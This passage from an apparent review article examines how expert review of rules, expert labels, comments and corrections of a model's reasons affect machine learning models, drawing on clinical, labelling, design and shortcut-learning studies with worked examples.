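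The two units were also connected, since both hospitals belong to one academic health system and use the same brand of record software. The researchers sent the survey to clinicians who worked at either unit or both, so some of the experts may have known the external unit's patients and habits firsthand. Developers can't count on such knowledge when their model is going to a hospital that none of the experts has visited.

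Digitale and colleagues also report that the AUC dropped less between the two units after expert review, by 0.013 to 0.017 instead of 0.026. The size of the drop is a poor measure of how well a model transfers, because a model can reduce it by performing worse in the unit where it was trained, and a model that guessed at random would show no drop at all. With seven rules deleted, more than half of the apparent improvement came from a lower AUC in the training unit.

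### An early warning system

In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) let experts rewrite rules as well as rate them. Their system is meant to warn staff up to three hours before a patient's blood pressure or oxygen level becomes dangerously low. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on second-by-second readings from an intensive care unit in Guangzhou. They extracted 3,198 rules from the forest and used LASSO to reduce them to 389.

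Three experts scored the plausibility of each rule from 1 to 3, while the researchers ranked the rules by accuracy. This left 180 rules. A panel of 15 experts then studied the cases in which each rule had raised an alarm and voted on changes to its conditions. Finally, a computer search set new thresholds for the rewritten rules.

On test patients from the same hospital, the F1 score was 0.48 for the forest's rules, 0.52 after LASSO and 0.56 for the finished system. The finished system scored 0.53 on 4,177 American patients. On those same patients, the random forest scored 0.48 with its threshold tuned for F1, 0.46 with the default threshold and 0.20 with a threshold tuned by another criterion.

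It's hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the experts. The last stage combined their plausibility scores, a ranking by accuracy, their rewritten conditions and an automatic search for thresholds, and any of these could have raised the score. To isolate the experts' contribution, one would delete the 209 least accurate rules by computer, run the same threshold search on the other 180, and compare the result with the finished system. The main comparisons are instead between the finished system and the random forest, which had neither the pruning nor the search.

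Wang and colleagues also do not fully explain how the rules were pruned. They write that they excluded rules that had the lowest plausibility score and were also in the least accurate third. A third of 389 is about 130, so this criterion could not have removed 209 rules. The only other reason they mention for excluding a rule is that it required the same vital sign to be both rising and falling, but a computer could check for this without an expert.

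*Rule Forest* (2025) comes closer to the missing control. It describes a model that predicts rare outcomes from a list of questions written by a language model. Replacing eight of those questions with eight from experts raised precision by roughly 60%. However, the experts wrote questions rather than reviewing them, and their questions went through a different similarity filter, so this comparison is imperfect too.

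The results from Guangzhou also don't fit the idea that expert review mainly helps a model to transfer. The finished system beat the forest's rules by 0.08 at home and beat the forest by 0.05 to 0.07 in America, depending on which of its two better thresholds one uses, so its advantage was no larger abroad. If the experts had been removing local quirks, we would expect the system to do worse at home, as in the other two studies, and better elsewhere. An improvement in both places seems more likely to come from better tuning, or from experts adding useful conditions.

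In America, the expert system had a higher F1 score than the tuned forest but caught fewer emergencies, 1,045 of 2,529 compared with 1,109. The F1 scores imply that about three quarters of the expert system's alarms were correct, compared with slightly more than half of the forest's. The expert system's warnings also came later, at a median of 20 minutes before the emergency instead of 40. A unit whose nurses have begun to ignore alarms might still prefer the expert system, but one that needs time to fetch a doctor might not.

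### Why a rule can work at one hospital and fail at another

LASSO keeps a rule because it helps to predict outcomes at the home hospital. Deleting that rule will usually reduce accuracy there, whatever the reason for the pattern. At another hospital, the effect depends on whether the pattern still holds. The rules about oxygen ratios worked only where the records had the same gaps and someone had filled them with the same average.

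Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, measured how well different kinds of information predict mortality in patients outside the training data. He trained models on 7,762 patients from the same Boston hospital and tested them on later patients there and on patients from 204 other hospitals.

| Information in the model | AUC at the same hospital | AUC at the other hospitals |
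|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Also trends over 48 hours | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Also when and how often staff took measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in a patient's condition were useful at every hospital, but the timing of measurements helped only at the hospital where the model was trained, presumably because it reflects when that hospital's staff become worried. Pike left the coma scale out of every model because the databases differed in which parts of it they recorded, how they coded it and how they handled responses that staff could not assess. The clinicians' disagreement had already exposed a problem with this score in 2020.

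Pike's other results complicate the case for leaving out the timing of measurements, which an expert might reasonably recommend to developers. When he trained on the multi-hospital data instead, timing improved predictions at hospitals the model had not seen, and in Boston too. It still did so when he cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals mattered more than the number of patients. Training on data from many hospitals can apparently provide some of the benefit that expert review gives a model trained on data from one.

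A stricter policy would be to keep only features that experts believe cause the outcome, on the theory that causes work the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) on 16 tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital and length of stay in intensive care. They used published research and a medical practitioner's advice to choose the causal features. In every task, a model with all the features was more accurate than one with only the causal features, both at the sites it was trained on and at new ones.

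Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the test suited the larger models. In three of the datasets with the widest gaps, many of the supposedly causal features were the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between sites, while many of the others hardly changed. They also ran a simulation to show when leaving features out pays. In a simplified version, the outcome is

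y = x + s·r + noise

where x is a cause, r is a suspect feature, and s is the strength of r's link with the outcome at a given site. At home s is 1. If x, r and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, a model with both features has an average squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² at a new site. A model with only x, refusing to rely on r, has an error of 1 + s².

| Strength of the suspect link (s) | Error with both features | Error with the cause only |
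|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as home) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (link gone) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (link reversed) | 5 | 2 |

In this example, leaving out the suspect feature helps only if its link with the outcome loses more than half its strength. An expert who correctly identifies a pattern as a local accident can therefore still make the model worse by removing it, if the same pattern is common at other hospitals. Developers need her to judge how far the pattern will change, which is harder than judging whether it makes medical sense.

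Nastl and Hardt's policy was also much more drastic than rule review. For hospital deaths, they counted only 5 of 7,491 features as definitely causal, whereas Digitale and colleagues got their best result by deleting 3 of 46 rules. Gennatas and colleagues also saw a decline when only 53 rules were left. Together, these results suggest that removing a few badly disputed rules works better than keeping only those that experts endorse.

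There is still little evidence for any such policy. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, found 18 papers published up to August 2023 on building clinical models that work in new populations. Several of the methods require experts to identify features that are specific to one site, such as a hospital's watermark on a heart tracing. The review concludes that researchers still need to compare these methods on real data.

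### When the experts are wrong

The researchers attributed the disagreement over six of the 12 most disputed rules in the 2020 study to mistakes by the clinicians. In two cases, the clinicians expected patients over about 75 or 80 to be at high risk, but those whose other measurements were good did not die unusually often. In the other four, the clinicians underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood, although earlier research had linked both to death.

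The penalty treats these cases the same way as the miscoded coma scores. It shrinks a correct rule about urea, even though a new hospital's patients will presumably also die more often when their urea is high. Dividing by the spread of answers can make this worse, because if every clinician shares the same misconception, the spread is small and the penalty is heaviest.

Digitale and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with their most disputed rule. The clinicians saw that the children had been on a ventilator for 12 hours, and may have imagined children whom a doctor already considered ready to come off it. But the figure meant only that 12 hours had passed, and most children needed several days. The model's estimate was also unreliable. The success rate for this group was 0 in the training data, but 0.2 in the home test set and 0.4 at the external unit. Deleting the rule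 could therefore have been right even if the clinicians had misread the question.

Some of the disagreement in that study may also come from how the researchers defined success. They counted a success only if staff removed the breathing tube and the child then managed without it for 48 hours. A child who could have breathed alone, but whose doctor chose to wait, counted the same as one who failed. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore mainly predicts when doctors decide to remove the tube, whereas clinicians may have been rating the child's ability to breathe without it.

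Experts can also fail to anticipate what a model finds. Witschel, Laurenzi and colleagues (2023), in *An Early Warning System that combines Machine Learning and a Rule-Based Approach*, tried to predict when cancer patients would need an unplanned visit to a doctor, using the symptom diaries of 266 patients. A medical expert discussed some past cases and then wrote his own rules. None of them matched any of the 166 diary entries that preceded a visit by three days or less. In testing, the learned rules caught 47 of these entries but also raised 263 false alarms. The expert's rules may have described emergencies that should have led to a visit but didn't.

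Reviewers may also disagree. In *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), two experts reviewed the same rules that a language model had proposed for configuring software. One ended up with eight rules and the other with six, but the two sets did equally well in the tests. Digitale and colleagues also found that answers varied with the reviewers' role and experience, yet using only the senior doctors' ratings hardly changed the results. The choice of reviewer may matter less than these disagreements suggest, at least when a few rules account for most of the benefit.

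Investigating each serious disagreement before changing the model would be safer than applying an automatic penalty. Gennatas and colleagues could then have corrected the coma scores, added a variable for breathing tubes, and left the urea rules alone. None of the three intensive care studies compared this approach with automatic shrinking or deletion, so they don't show how much it would improve accuracy.

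Investigation also lets experts give answers that don't fit on a five-point scale. When two medical experts discussed 12 of the computer's rules with Witschel and colleagues, they accepted three, rejected three and modified six. They added conditions to two of the six, such as a decline in wellbeing over several days. They thought the other four pointed to a real problem but that a visit was the wrong response. One rule picked out patients receiving palliative care whose wellbeing had fallen sharply, and the experts suggested that the system alert the home care service instead.

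## How much do expert labels and comments improve a model?

Developers rarely ask experts to review rules. They more often ask them to label examples, and now also to comment on a language model's output. A model that learns from labels obviously needs them, but developers want to know how much another hundred labels or comments would improve it, and whether those have to come from an expert.

### Choosing which cases to label

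Active learning is meant to get more out of each label by asking a person about the cases where the model is least certain, then retraining it and asking again. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(x) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) is the model's probability that case x has label y, and the sum covers every possible label. Suppose a model has estimated the chance of pneumonia in three unlabelled X-rays.

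| X-ray | Chance of pneumonia | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.29 |
| B | 60% | 0.97 |
| C | 20% | 0.72 |

The program would send B to the radiologist. With two possible labels, the case closest to 50% always has the highest entropy, so the formula matters more when there are more than two. Other methods select cases that differ from one another, or cases on which several models disagree.

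The usual theory of active learning assumes that the person's answer is always right. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested active learning with real people, who make mistakes. They hired freelance workers online to sort 3,000 news articles by topic, 3,000 financial complaints by product and 3,000 film plots by genre. On average, the workers were right 74% of the time for news, 79% for complaints and 56.5% for films.

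Labelling mistakes are a particular problem for active learning because the cases a model is most uncertain about tend to be hard for people too. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) cites earlier research that found this and builds it into its model of labelling errors. A program that always selects the most uncertain case therefore selects the cases an expert is most likely to get wrong.

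Totakura and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing cases and workers, and none was best on all three datasets. Having several people label the same case tended to work better than trying to find the best person to label it. But on the news articles, even the three best methods did not beat a random choice of cases and workers by a statistically significant margin. Extra labels barely improved the news model, apparently because the 500 correct labels it started with were enough. When the researchers started one method with 50 or 100 correct labels instead, extra labels did improve its accuracy.

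Asking more people can't correct a mistake they all make. For 89 of the news articles, none of the ten workers gave the right topic.

Choosing examples at random has also done well in other recent comparisons. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested four selection strategies for detecting hate speech on TikTok. Entropy-based selection was often slightly ahead, but no strategy reliably beat random sampling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from selecting which examples to use when training language models on people's preferences, although it tested only one strategy, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. These results suggest that a developer with only a few hours of an expert's time would lose little by giving her randomly chosen cases to label, not that the labels are useless.

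The TikTok study also compared human labels with cheaper labels from a language model. A large set of the language model's labels gave better results at every level of spending with one underlying model, but human labels gave better results with another, a German version of BERT.

### Rules that label many examples at once

Experts could often state their reason for a label as a rule. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which experts write such rules as labelling functions, short programs that label every example they apply to and skip the rest. One function helps to search medical papers for chemicals that cause diseases. If the word "causes" appears between a chemical and a disease, the function returns "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease does. If the word doesn't appear between them, it returns nothing.

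An expert only has to write this function once to label every such sentence in the collection. Some labels will be wrong, because the function also returns "true" for "there is no evidence that aspirin causes diabetes".

Different functions can contradict each other, so Snorkel estimates how accurate each one is. It does this without any correct answers, by looking at how often the functions agree. In a simplified example, three functions label the same sentences and make their mistakes independently. If their accuracies are a₁, a₂ and a₃, the first two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

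agreement between 1 and 2 = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Each pair of functions gives such an equation. Suppose functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of sentences, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. If all three are better than guessing, the only solution is accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, respectively.

Now suppose function 1 labels a sentence "true" and the other two label it "false". A majority vote would make it false. But if true and false sentences are equally common, the odds that it is true are

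(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1.5

or a probability of 60%. Snorkel trains the final model on such probabilities instead of definite labels. It also has to look for functions that share mistakes, since two functions with the same flaw will agree often and look more accurate than they are.

The final model can learn from words that none of the functions mention, so adding documents can improve it without further work from the expert. In a task using medical records, increasing the number of documents from 100 to 50,000 raised the F1 score by 8.1 points out of 100 with no change to the functions.

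Ratner and colleagues ran a two-day workshop for researchers from fields such as bioinformatics to test whether the method saves time. The participants spent seven hours learning the method, including two and a half hours writing functions, most of them only a line or two long. The 14 participants whose results the paper reports built models with an average F1 score of 30.4 out of 100. Models trained on seven hours of hand labelling averaged 20.9, and eight of the 14 participants matched or beat them.

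However, the researchers only simulated the seven hours of labelling. They drew random samples of 2,500 labels, at about ten seconds per label, from a set that crowd workers had made. The figure of 20.9 comes from 15 samples. With 55 samples, the average was 22.5, which reduces the participants' advantage from 45% to 35%.

The task was also to find pairs of people whom a text described as married, and a bioinformatician knows no more about that than a crowd worker. The study is reasonable evidence that people who can program should spend a day writing functions rather than labelling, but it provides little evidence about the value of expertise.

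Later researchers questioned even the first point. Methods like this usually need some correct labels to tune the final model. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) reported that training a model directly on those labels almost always gave better results. For most datasets, slightly more than ten examples per category were enough.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced this result but attributed it to easy tests. On four of six older datasets, hand labelling matched labelling functions after fewer than 200 examples. On two harder datasets, with 31 and 77 categories, it needed more than 1,000.

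Their most relevant test of expertise was finding unfair clauses in websites' terms of service. One of the researchers, a law graduate student, wrote the functions after looking at 24 examples. A model trained on her functions and then on correct labels stayed about 5% ahead of one trained on the correct labels alone. Her functions evidently contained information that the 200 available labels did not, though hand labelling might have caught up if there had been more labels.

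Zhang and colleagues also mention that language models can now write labelling functions. An expert might then only have to check them, much as clinicians reviewed rules in the intensive care studies.

### Designers' feedback on a language model

Experts can often explain what is wrong with a language model's output or fix it themselves, as well as label it good or bad. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) compared several forms of feedback on a model that writes the code for web pages.

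The researchers asked 21 professional designers at a large technology company to respond to pages the model had generated. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each of four tasks: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, marking regions of a page and commenting on them (the researchers call this sketching), and editing the page directly.

The researchers then turned all the feedback into pairs of a better and a worse page. For edits, the better page was the designer's own version. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page to follow the designer's suggestions. Separately for each form of feedback, they used the pairs to train a second model that scores pages, then trained the page generator to produce pages with higher scores.

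| Form of feedback | Items collected | How often researchers agreed with the designers | Effect on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better page | 1,063 | 49.2% | none, or slightly worse |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | none, or slightly worse |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | largest improvement |
| Edits | 64 | 76.1% | improvement |

The third column comes from a check in which six of the researchers looked at the pairs without knowing which page was supposed to be better. They agreed with the designers' choices between two pages no more often than expected by chance.

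As a baseline, Wu and colleagues also trained the generator with a scoring model that used no feedback from designers. This improved the generator too, so comparing the designer-trained versions only with the original generator would have exaggerated the benefit of designers' feedback. The version trained on sketches still performed best.

The designers' 64 edits improved the model, but their 1,063 choices between two pages did not, even though a designer could make about 16 choices in the time it took to edit one page. Wu and colleagues think the choices were too inconsistent to learn from. Often both pages had flaws, and a designer could only say which was less bad. An edit shows what the designer would have done instead, and two designers can fix the same page differently without contradicting each other.

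The poor result for comments may be due to the language model's limits rather than the designers' feedback. Another designer may understand a comment such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy", but here a language model had to use it to produce a better page. A stronger model might have produced better pages from the same comments.

The judging is a bigger problem. Six members of the research team, apparently the same six who had checked the pairs, compared the finished generators. They did not know which generator had made each page, so simple favouritism is ruled out. But they had disagreed with about half of the designers' choices, so a generator that had learned those choices perfectly might still have lost. Independent designers would have been better judges of whether a generator had learned what designers want.

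In a second round, the researchers applied the scoring model trained on sketches to a newer generator, Qwen3-Coder. The judges preferred the resulting pages to those of GPT-5, then a leading model, even though the designers had given only 181 pieces of feedback. But Qwen3-Coder without the designers' feedback also beat the older, similarly sized generator with it. Waiting for the next generation of models can therefore improve results more than collecting feedback on the current one, at least when models improve as fast as they did in 2025.

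### How many comments are enough?

In *CARF*, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) trained a model on experts' comments without first having another model act on them. The task was to screen studies for a systematic review, which gathers all the research on a question. The review covered ways of finding out what people died of, including interviews with relatives when no doctor had certified the death. Experts had to read thousands of abstracts to decide which studies were eligible.

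A language model read each abstract without seeing the expert's decision, and wrote out its reasoning and decision. On 3,833 training abstracts, it disagreed with the experts 1,346 times. For each disagreement, an expert wrote a note explaining what was wrong with the model's reasoning. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the reasoning, the notes and the experts' decisions.

To find out how much the number of notes mattered, they repeated the training with only 100 or 500 notes but kept all the experts' decisions. They tested every version on 1,000 other abstracts, 166 of which were eligible.

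| Training | Eligible studies found | Ineligible studies let through | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' decisions only | 151 | 106 | 0.714 |
| With reasoning and 100 notes | 153 | 108 | 0.717 |
| With reasoning and 500 notes | 160 | 137 | 0.691 |
| With reasoning and all 1,346 notes | 160 | 119 | 0.719 |

More notes did not steadily improve the model. Going from 100 to 500 notes helped it find seven more eligible studies, but it also let through 29 more ineligible ones, so it may simply have become more lenient. With the other 846 notes added, the model found no more eligible studies, though it let through 18 fewer ineligible ones. The researchers trained each version only once, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

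Missing an eligible study is worse than letting through an ineligible one, because a reviewer will catch the ineligible study when she reads the full text. By that standard, the notes may have been worth writing. But Claude Sonnet-5, a general model that the researchers did not train for the task, found 153 eligible studies and let through 117 ineligible ones. The model that used 1,346 expert notes and thousands of expert decisions found seven more eligible studies.

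Agarwal and colleagues report a larger difference between the full version and one trained on the first model's reasoning, with no human input. The latter found as many eligible studies but let through 325 ineligible ones. They attribute the difference to expert reasoning. However, the version without human input also learned from the first model's decisions, about a third of which the experts had rejected. The version with only 100 notes let through 108 ineligible studies, so most of the improvement probably came from the experts' decisions rather than their explanations. Testing a version trained on the first model's reasoning and all the correct decisions, but no notes, would have settled the question.

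As a side effect, the notes also taught the trained model to reconsider its initial decisions and usually exclude the study, because most notes explained why the first model should have excluded a study it had included. Exclusion was right for most studies, but the trained model missed six eligible studies, four of which it had initially decided to include. When experts comment only on mistakes, the model will also learn any pattern in those mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also giving feedback that confirms correct inclusions.

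### Corrections from a simulated expert

Developers can also store a correction as a rule that a program applies to later questions, without retraining the language model. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this, FD-SCoPE, in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*. It answers questions about a table of 159 records from cancer drug trials, including questions whose answers the table doesn't state. For instance, a question might ask which protein a drug targets when the table gives only the drug's name. The system works out a rule for deriving the answer and, where it can, writes a short program to apply it.

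The researchers had 1,500 such questions of 31 types. They gave the system corrections on 299 of them, and it used these to write 24 new programs. They then tested it on the other 1,201 questions. The share of correct derived values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. In a second experiment, the corrections covered only half of the trials, and accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had learned rules it could apply to new trials and had not just memorised answers.

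But the researchers simulated the expert by supplying the correct answers automatically, so no clinician made any of these corrections. Unlike a simulated expert, clinicians can get tired, misread questions and disagree with colleagues.

The system also had an advantage because it was learning to write programs, and the correct answers came from programs that the researchers had written, one for each type of question. Every type of question therefore had a simple rule to find. A real clinician's judgement may not follow any rule that short. The rise to 92.6% shows that the system can keep and reuse consistent corrections, but it would probably be smaller with corrections from real clinicians. The result also doesn't measure how much of a clinician's time the corrections would take.

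The gain also varied widely by question type. The F1 score on questions about dosing schedules rose from 21.0% to 93.1%, while scores on 20 of the 31 types changed by less than one point. The other systems in the study also did badly on dosing schedules, so the answers may depend on conventions that a model can learn only from examples. Correcting a model is most useful when it lacks a rule that comes up often.

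The system got much worse at one type of question. Its score on 17 questions about drugs that block the growth of blood vessels fell from 100% to 5.9%, because it reused a rule it had learned for a similar type. Every correction had been right, but the system applied one too widely. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert should approve each learned rule before the system uses it. That seems sensible, but they did not test whether an expert would have caught this error.

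### When experts disagree

Real experts often give several right answers to a question, while a simulated expert gives only one. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to fit a language model separately to each of nine experts, who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical soundness, market size and innovativeness. The researchers measured how often the model's score exactly matched each expert's.

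With no information about the experts, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. The researchers then adapted it in several ways, including showing it examples, training it further and directly editing its weights. With the best method for each expert, the model matched between 23% and 46% of their scores. These figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a current model might do better.

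Some of the difficulty would remain with any model. When the researchers asked experts to score some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. This may be based on as few as eight scores, because the reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth. Even so, a model can't be expected to match scores that experts can't reproduce themselves.

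Asking the experts how they decide didn't help much. The researchers first edited the model using only an expert's background, then added the expert's own account of their criteria. With that addition, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, by 13 percentage points in one case, and rose for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring, so they may have been describing how they thought they had decided. Other methods that depend on experts' explanations, including the correction of a model's reasons, may have the same problem.

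Expert judgement can also bring a model closer to the experts' views without making it more accurate. Park, Megahed and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models*, studied a model that predicted whether a company would win a contract at a given price. Salespeople knew that a higher price should lower the chances of winning, but at prices above those in the training data the model sometimes predicted the reverse. The researchers combined the model's predictions with the salespeople's judgement, giving that judgement more weight for deals unlike any in the training data. The predictions moved much closer to the salespeople's view but became slightly less accurate on the test data. The salespeople could still have been right about very high prices, since a test set of ordinary deals would hardly show it.

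Developers usually deal with disagreement among experts by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. Suppose four experts score two proposals from 1 to 5. The first gets 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the second gets 1, 1, 5 and 5. Both average 3, so a model trained on averages learns that they are equally good, even though the experts agree that the first is mediocre and are split on the second. Perhaps two engineers believe the second can't work and two investors see a huge market for it. Averaging removes that disagreement, which a person deciding whether to fund the proposal would want to know about.

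A majority vote can also discard the best-informed opinion. If one cardiologist and four general doctors read a heart tracing and only the cardiologist notices something, the vote will usually go against her.

Lin and colleagues suggest that models should represent several experts' views and show where the experts differ. This would require enough labels from each expert to learn that expert's standards, and the study's own results show how hard that is.

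Combining answers makes more sense when there is a fact to find and people make independent mistakes, which may be why repeated labelling tended to help Totakura and colleagues. But it isn't always clear whether people disagree because some are mistaken or because more than one answer is reasonable. All nine workers chose the official genre for only 19 of the 3,000 film plots. Some were no doubt careless, but a film can be both a comedy and a drama, and the workers could choose only one genre.

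## Can experts correct a model's reasons as well as its answers?

Doctors could object to the pneumonia model's asthma rule because they could read it. A neural network that classifies images has no rules like this to read. It might label every scan in a hospital correctly by detecting a mark that one scanner leaves in the corner, and a radiologist who checked only its answers would find nothing to correct. In explanatory interactive learning, the radiologist also sees what each answer depends on, and can reject the reason even when the answer is right.

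### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to a scanner that prints a small mark on each image. A network can match the labels by learning to recognise either the disease or the mark. As with asthma, more labelled scans from the same hospital would only confirm the pattern. Researchers call a cue like the mark a shortcut.

Medical models have learned many shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the make of the scanner, surgeons' markings on skin, and chest drains, which show that a doctor has already found something wrong. *CAMEO* (2026) cites an extreme case, a skin classifier that beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists even though researchers had erased the lesion from its training images. General-purpose models also use shortcuts. When *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts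 used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested one on separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays, wires from pacemakers and heart monitors were among its main cues.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured how much a misleading cue can reduce a model's accuracy. They added a small grey square to a corner of every image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The training images were all labelled correctly, but the shade of the square depended on the digit. In the test images the shade was random. Their network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same kind of network scored 96% on test digits without squares.

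### Two ways to correct a reason

Experts can correct a model's reasons only if they can see them. LIME, a program from 2016, repeatedly alters parts of an input and records how the prediction changes. Input gradients measure how much the prediction would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Either method can highlight the areas of an image that influence the prediction.

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe how an expert responds to a model's answer and the reason for it. If both are right, she does nothing. If the answer is wrong, she supplies the right label, as in active learning. If the answer is right but the reason is wrong, she marks the parts of the reason that shouldn't matter.

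Their method, CAIPI, turns those marks into new training examples. The program copies the image, changes the marked part (to a random value, for instance) and keeps the label. It adds one or more copies to the training data and retrains the model. A model that relies on the scanner's mark will get the copies wrong, so training pushes it towards using other features of the image.

Ross and colleagues had already proposed a different method, which leaves the data alone and changes the quantity that training minimises:

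L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

In this formula, n stands for an image, k for a possible label and j for a pixel. yₙₖ is 1 if k is the right label for image n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for that label. xₙⱼ is the brightness of pixel j in image n, and Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert has marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. ∂/∂xₙⱼ is the rate at which the sum after it changes as the pixel gets brighter. θᵢ is one of the model's internal weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

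The first term is large when the model gives the right labels low probabilities. The middle term is large when a slight change to a marked pixel would change the model's probabilities a lot. The last term is the same ridge penalty on large weights that the ventilator study used.

### A four-pixel example

Imagine scans with only four pixels, each either 0 (dark) or 1 (bright). Pixel 1 shows a diseased spot, pixels 2 and 3 show ordinary tissue, and pixel 4 is the scanner's mark. In the training data, every diseased patient's scan is (1, 0, 0, 1) and every healthy patient's is (0, 0, 0, 0). The model's estimated chance of disease is

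p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ − 2

The table compares three models, all with w₂ and w₃ at zero.

| Model relies on | w₁ | w₄ | Chance of disease, spot and mark | Chance of disease, spot only | Right-reasons term, before multiplying by λ₁ | Loss on CAIPI's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0 | 4 | 88% | 12% | 9.28 | 2.13 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 88% | 50% | 2.32 | 0.69 |
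| Spot | 4 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 0 | 0.13 |

All three models give the diseased training patients an 88% chance of disease and the healthy ones 12%. The first term of the loss is therefore 0.127 per scan for all three, so the labels can't be used to choose between them. The ridge penalty would be lowest for the model that relies on both pixels, because 2² + 2² is less than 4². That model would give a diseased patient only a 50% chance of disease if the scanner left no mark.

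Now the expert marks pixel 4 as irrelevant, so A is (0, 0, 0, 1). With two labels, the sum inside the right-reasons term is log p + log(1 − p), and its rate of change with pixel 4 is w₄(1 − 2p). For the model that relies on the mark, this is 4 × (1 − 1.76), or about −3.05, and its square is 9.28. If λ₁ is 0.01, that model's loss on the scan rises from 0.127 to 0.220, while the loss for the model that relies on the spot stays at 0.127.

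CAIPI achieves the same result by adding the scan (1, 0, 0, 0) with the label "diseased". The model that relies on the mark gives this patient a 12% chance of disease, so its loss on the copy is 2.13, while the model that relies on the spot does as well as before.

CAIPI works with any kind of model, but someone has to decide what to put in place of the marked part. The penalty needs no invented data, but it works only with models whose output changes smoothly with their input, such as neural networks. Someone also has to choose λ₁, and choosing it by accuracy on held-out data from the same hospital would lead to zero, as with the penalty on disputed rules. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. They found that a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one reduced the model to random guessing.

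After a program marked the grey squares in every training image as irrelevant, their network did about as well on the test digits as the one trained without squares. On a simpler artificial dataset, though, 50 marked examples (0.2% of the data) were enough to switch the network from one rule to another, provided that every batch of training examples included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also suggested a method for experts who can't say in advance what the right reasons are. It trains several models in turn, penalising each for relying on whatever the earlier ones relied on most. An expert then picks the model whose reasons make the most sense. On the digits, the second model already relied on the squares little enough to recover normal accuracy, without anyone having marked anything.

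### The 2018 experiments

Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on small pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading squares. Without corrections, the network classified 48% of the test images correctly. It reached 82% with one altered copy of every training image and 85% with three or five, about the same as with the right-reasons penalty.

These large gains came from a simulated expert who corrected every training image in a dataset of 70,000 pictures and never made a mistake. A real person could not do that by hand. She could say once that the squares are irrelevant and have a program correct the images, but a developer who knows that could simply remove the squares. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that removing a known shortcut from the data is easier and more effective than penalising a model for using it. Ross and colleagues would reply that an expert's marks may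 be imprecise, and that a mild penalty does less harm than deletion if she has marked something useful.

In another experiment, images of 25 coloured pixels followed two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. The labels fit both rules, so the researchers used corrections to push a model towards each rule in turn. This worked with a model designed to rely on few features, but corrections had little effect on a similar model that spreads its weight over many. An expert's correction therefore does little if the model cannot easily represent what she means.

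CAIPI also improved the explanations of a model that sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The words highlighted in the explanations more closely matched a list of relevant words generated by a statistical procedure.

The paper's only human participants were 17 students from an introductory deep learning course. They watched three short recordings of a system learning to classify images of nine black or white pixels. The correct rule was that an image is positive if both top corners are white. In every recording, the system got the first three images wrong and the last two right. The recordings differed only in the explanations, which highlighted the two pixels that supposedly mattered most.

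| Students who answered yes | No explanations | Explanations settled on the right rule | Explanations did not settle on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system learned to classify correctly | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| The system learned the correct rule | 35% | 65% | 12% |
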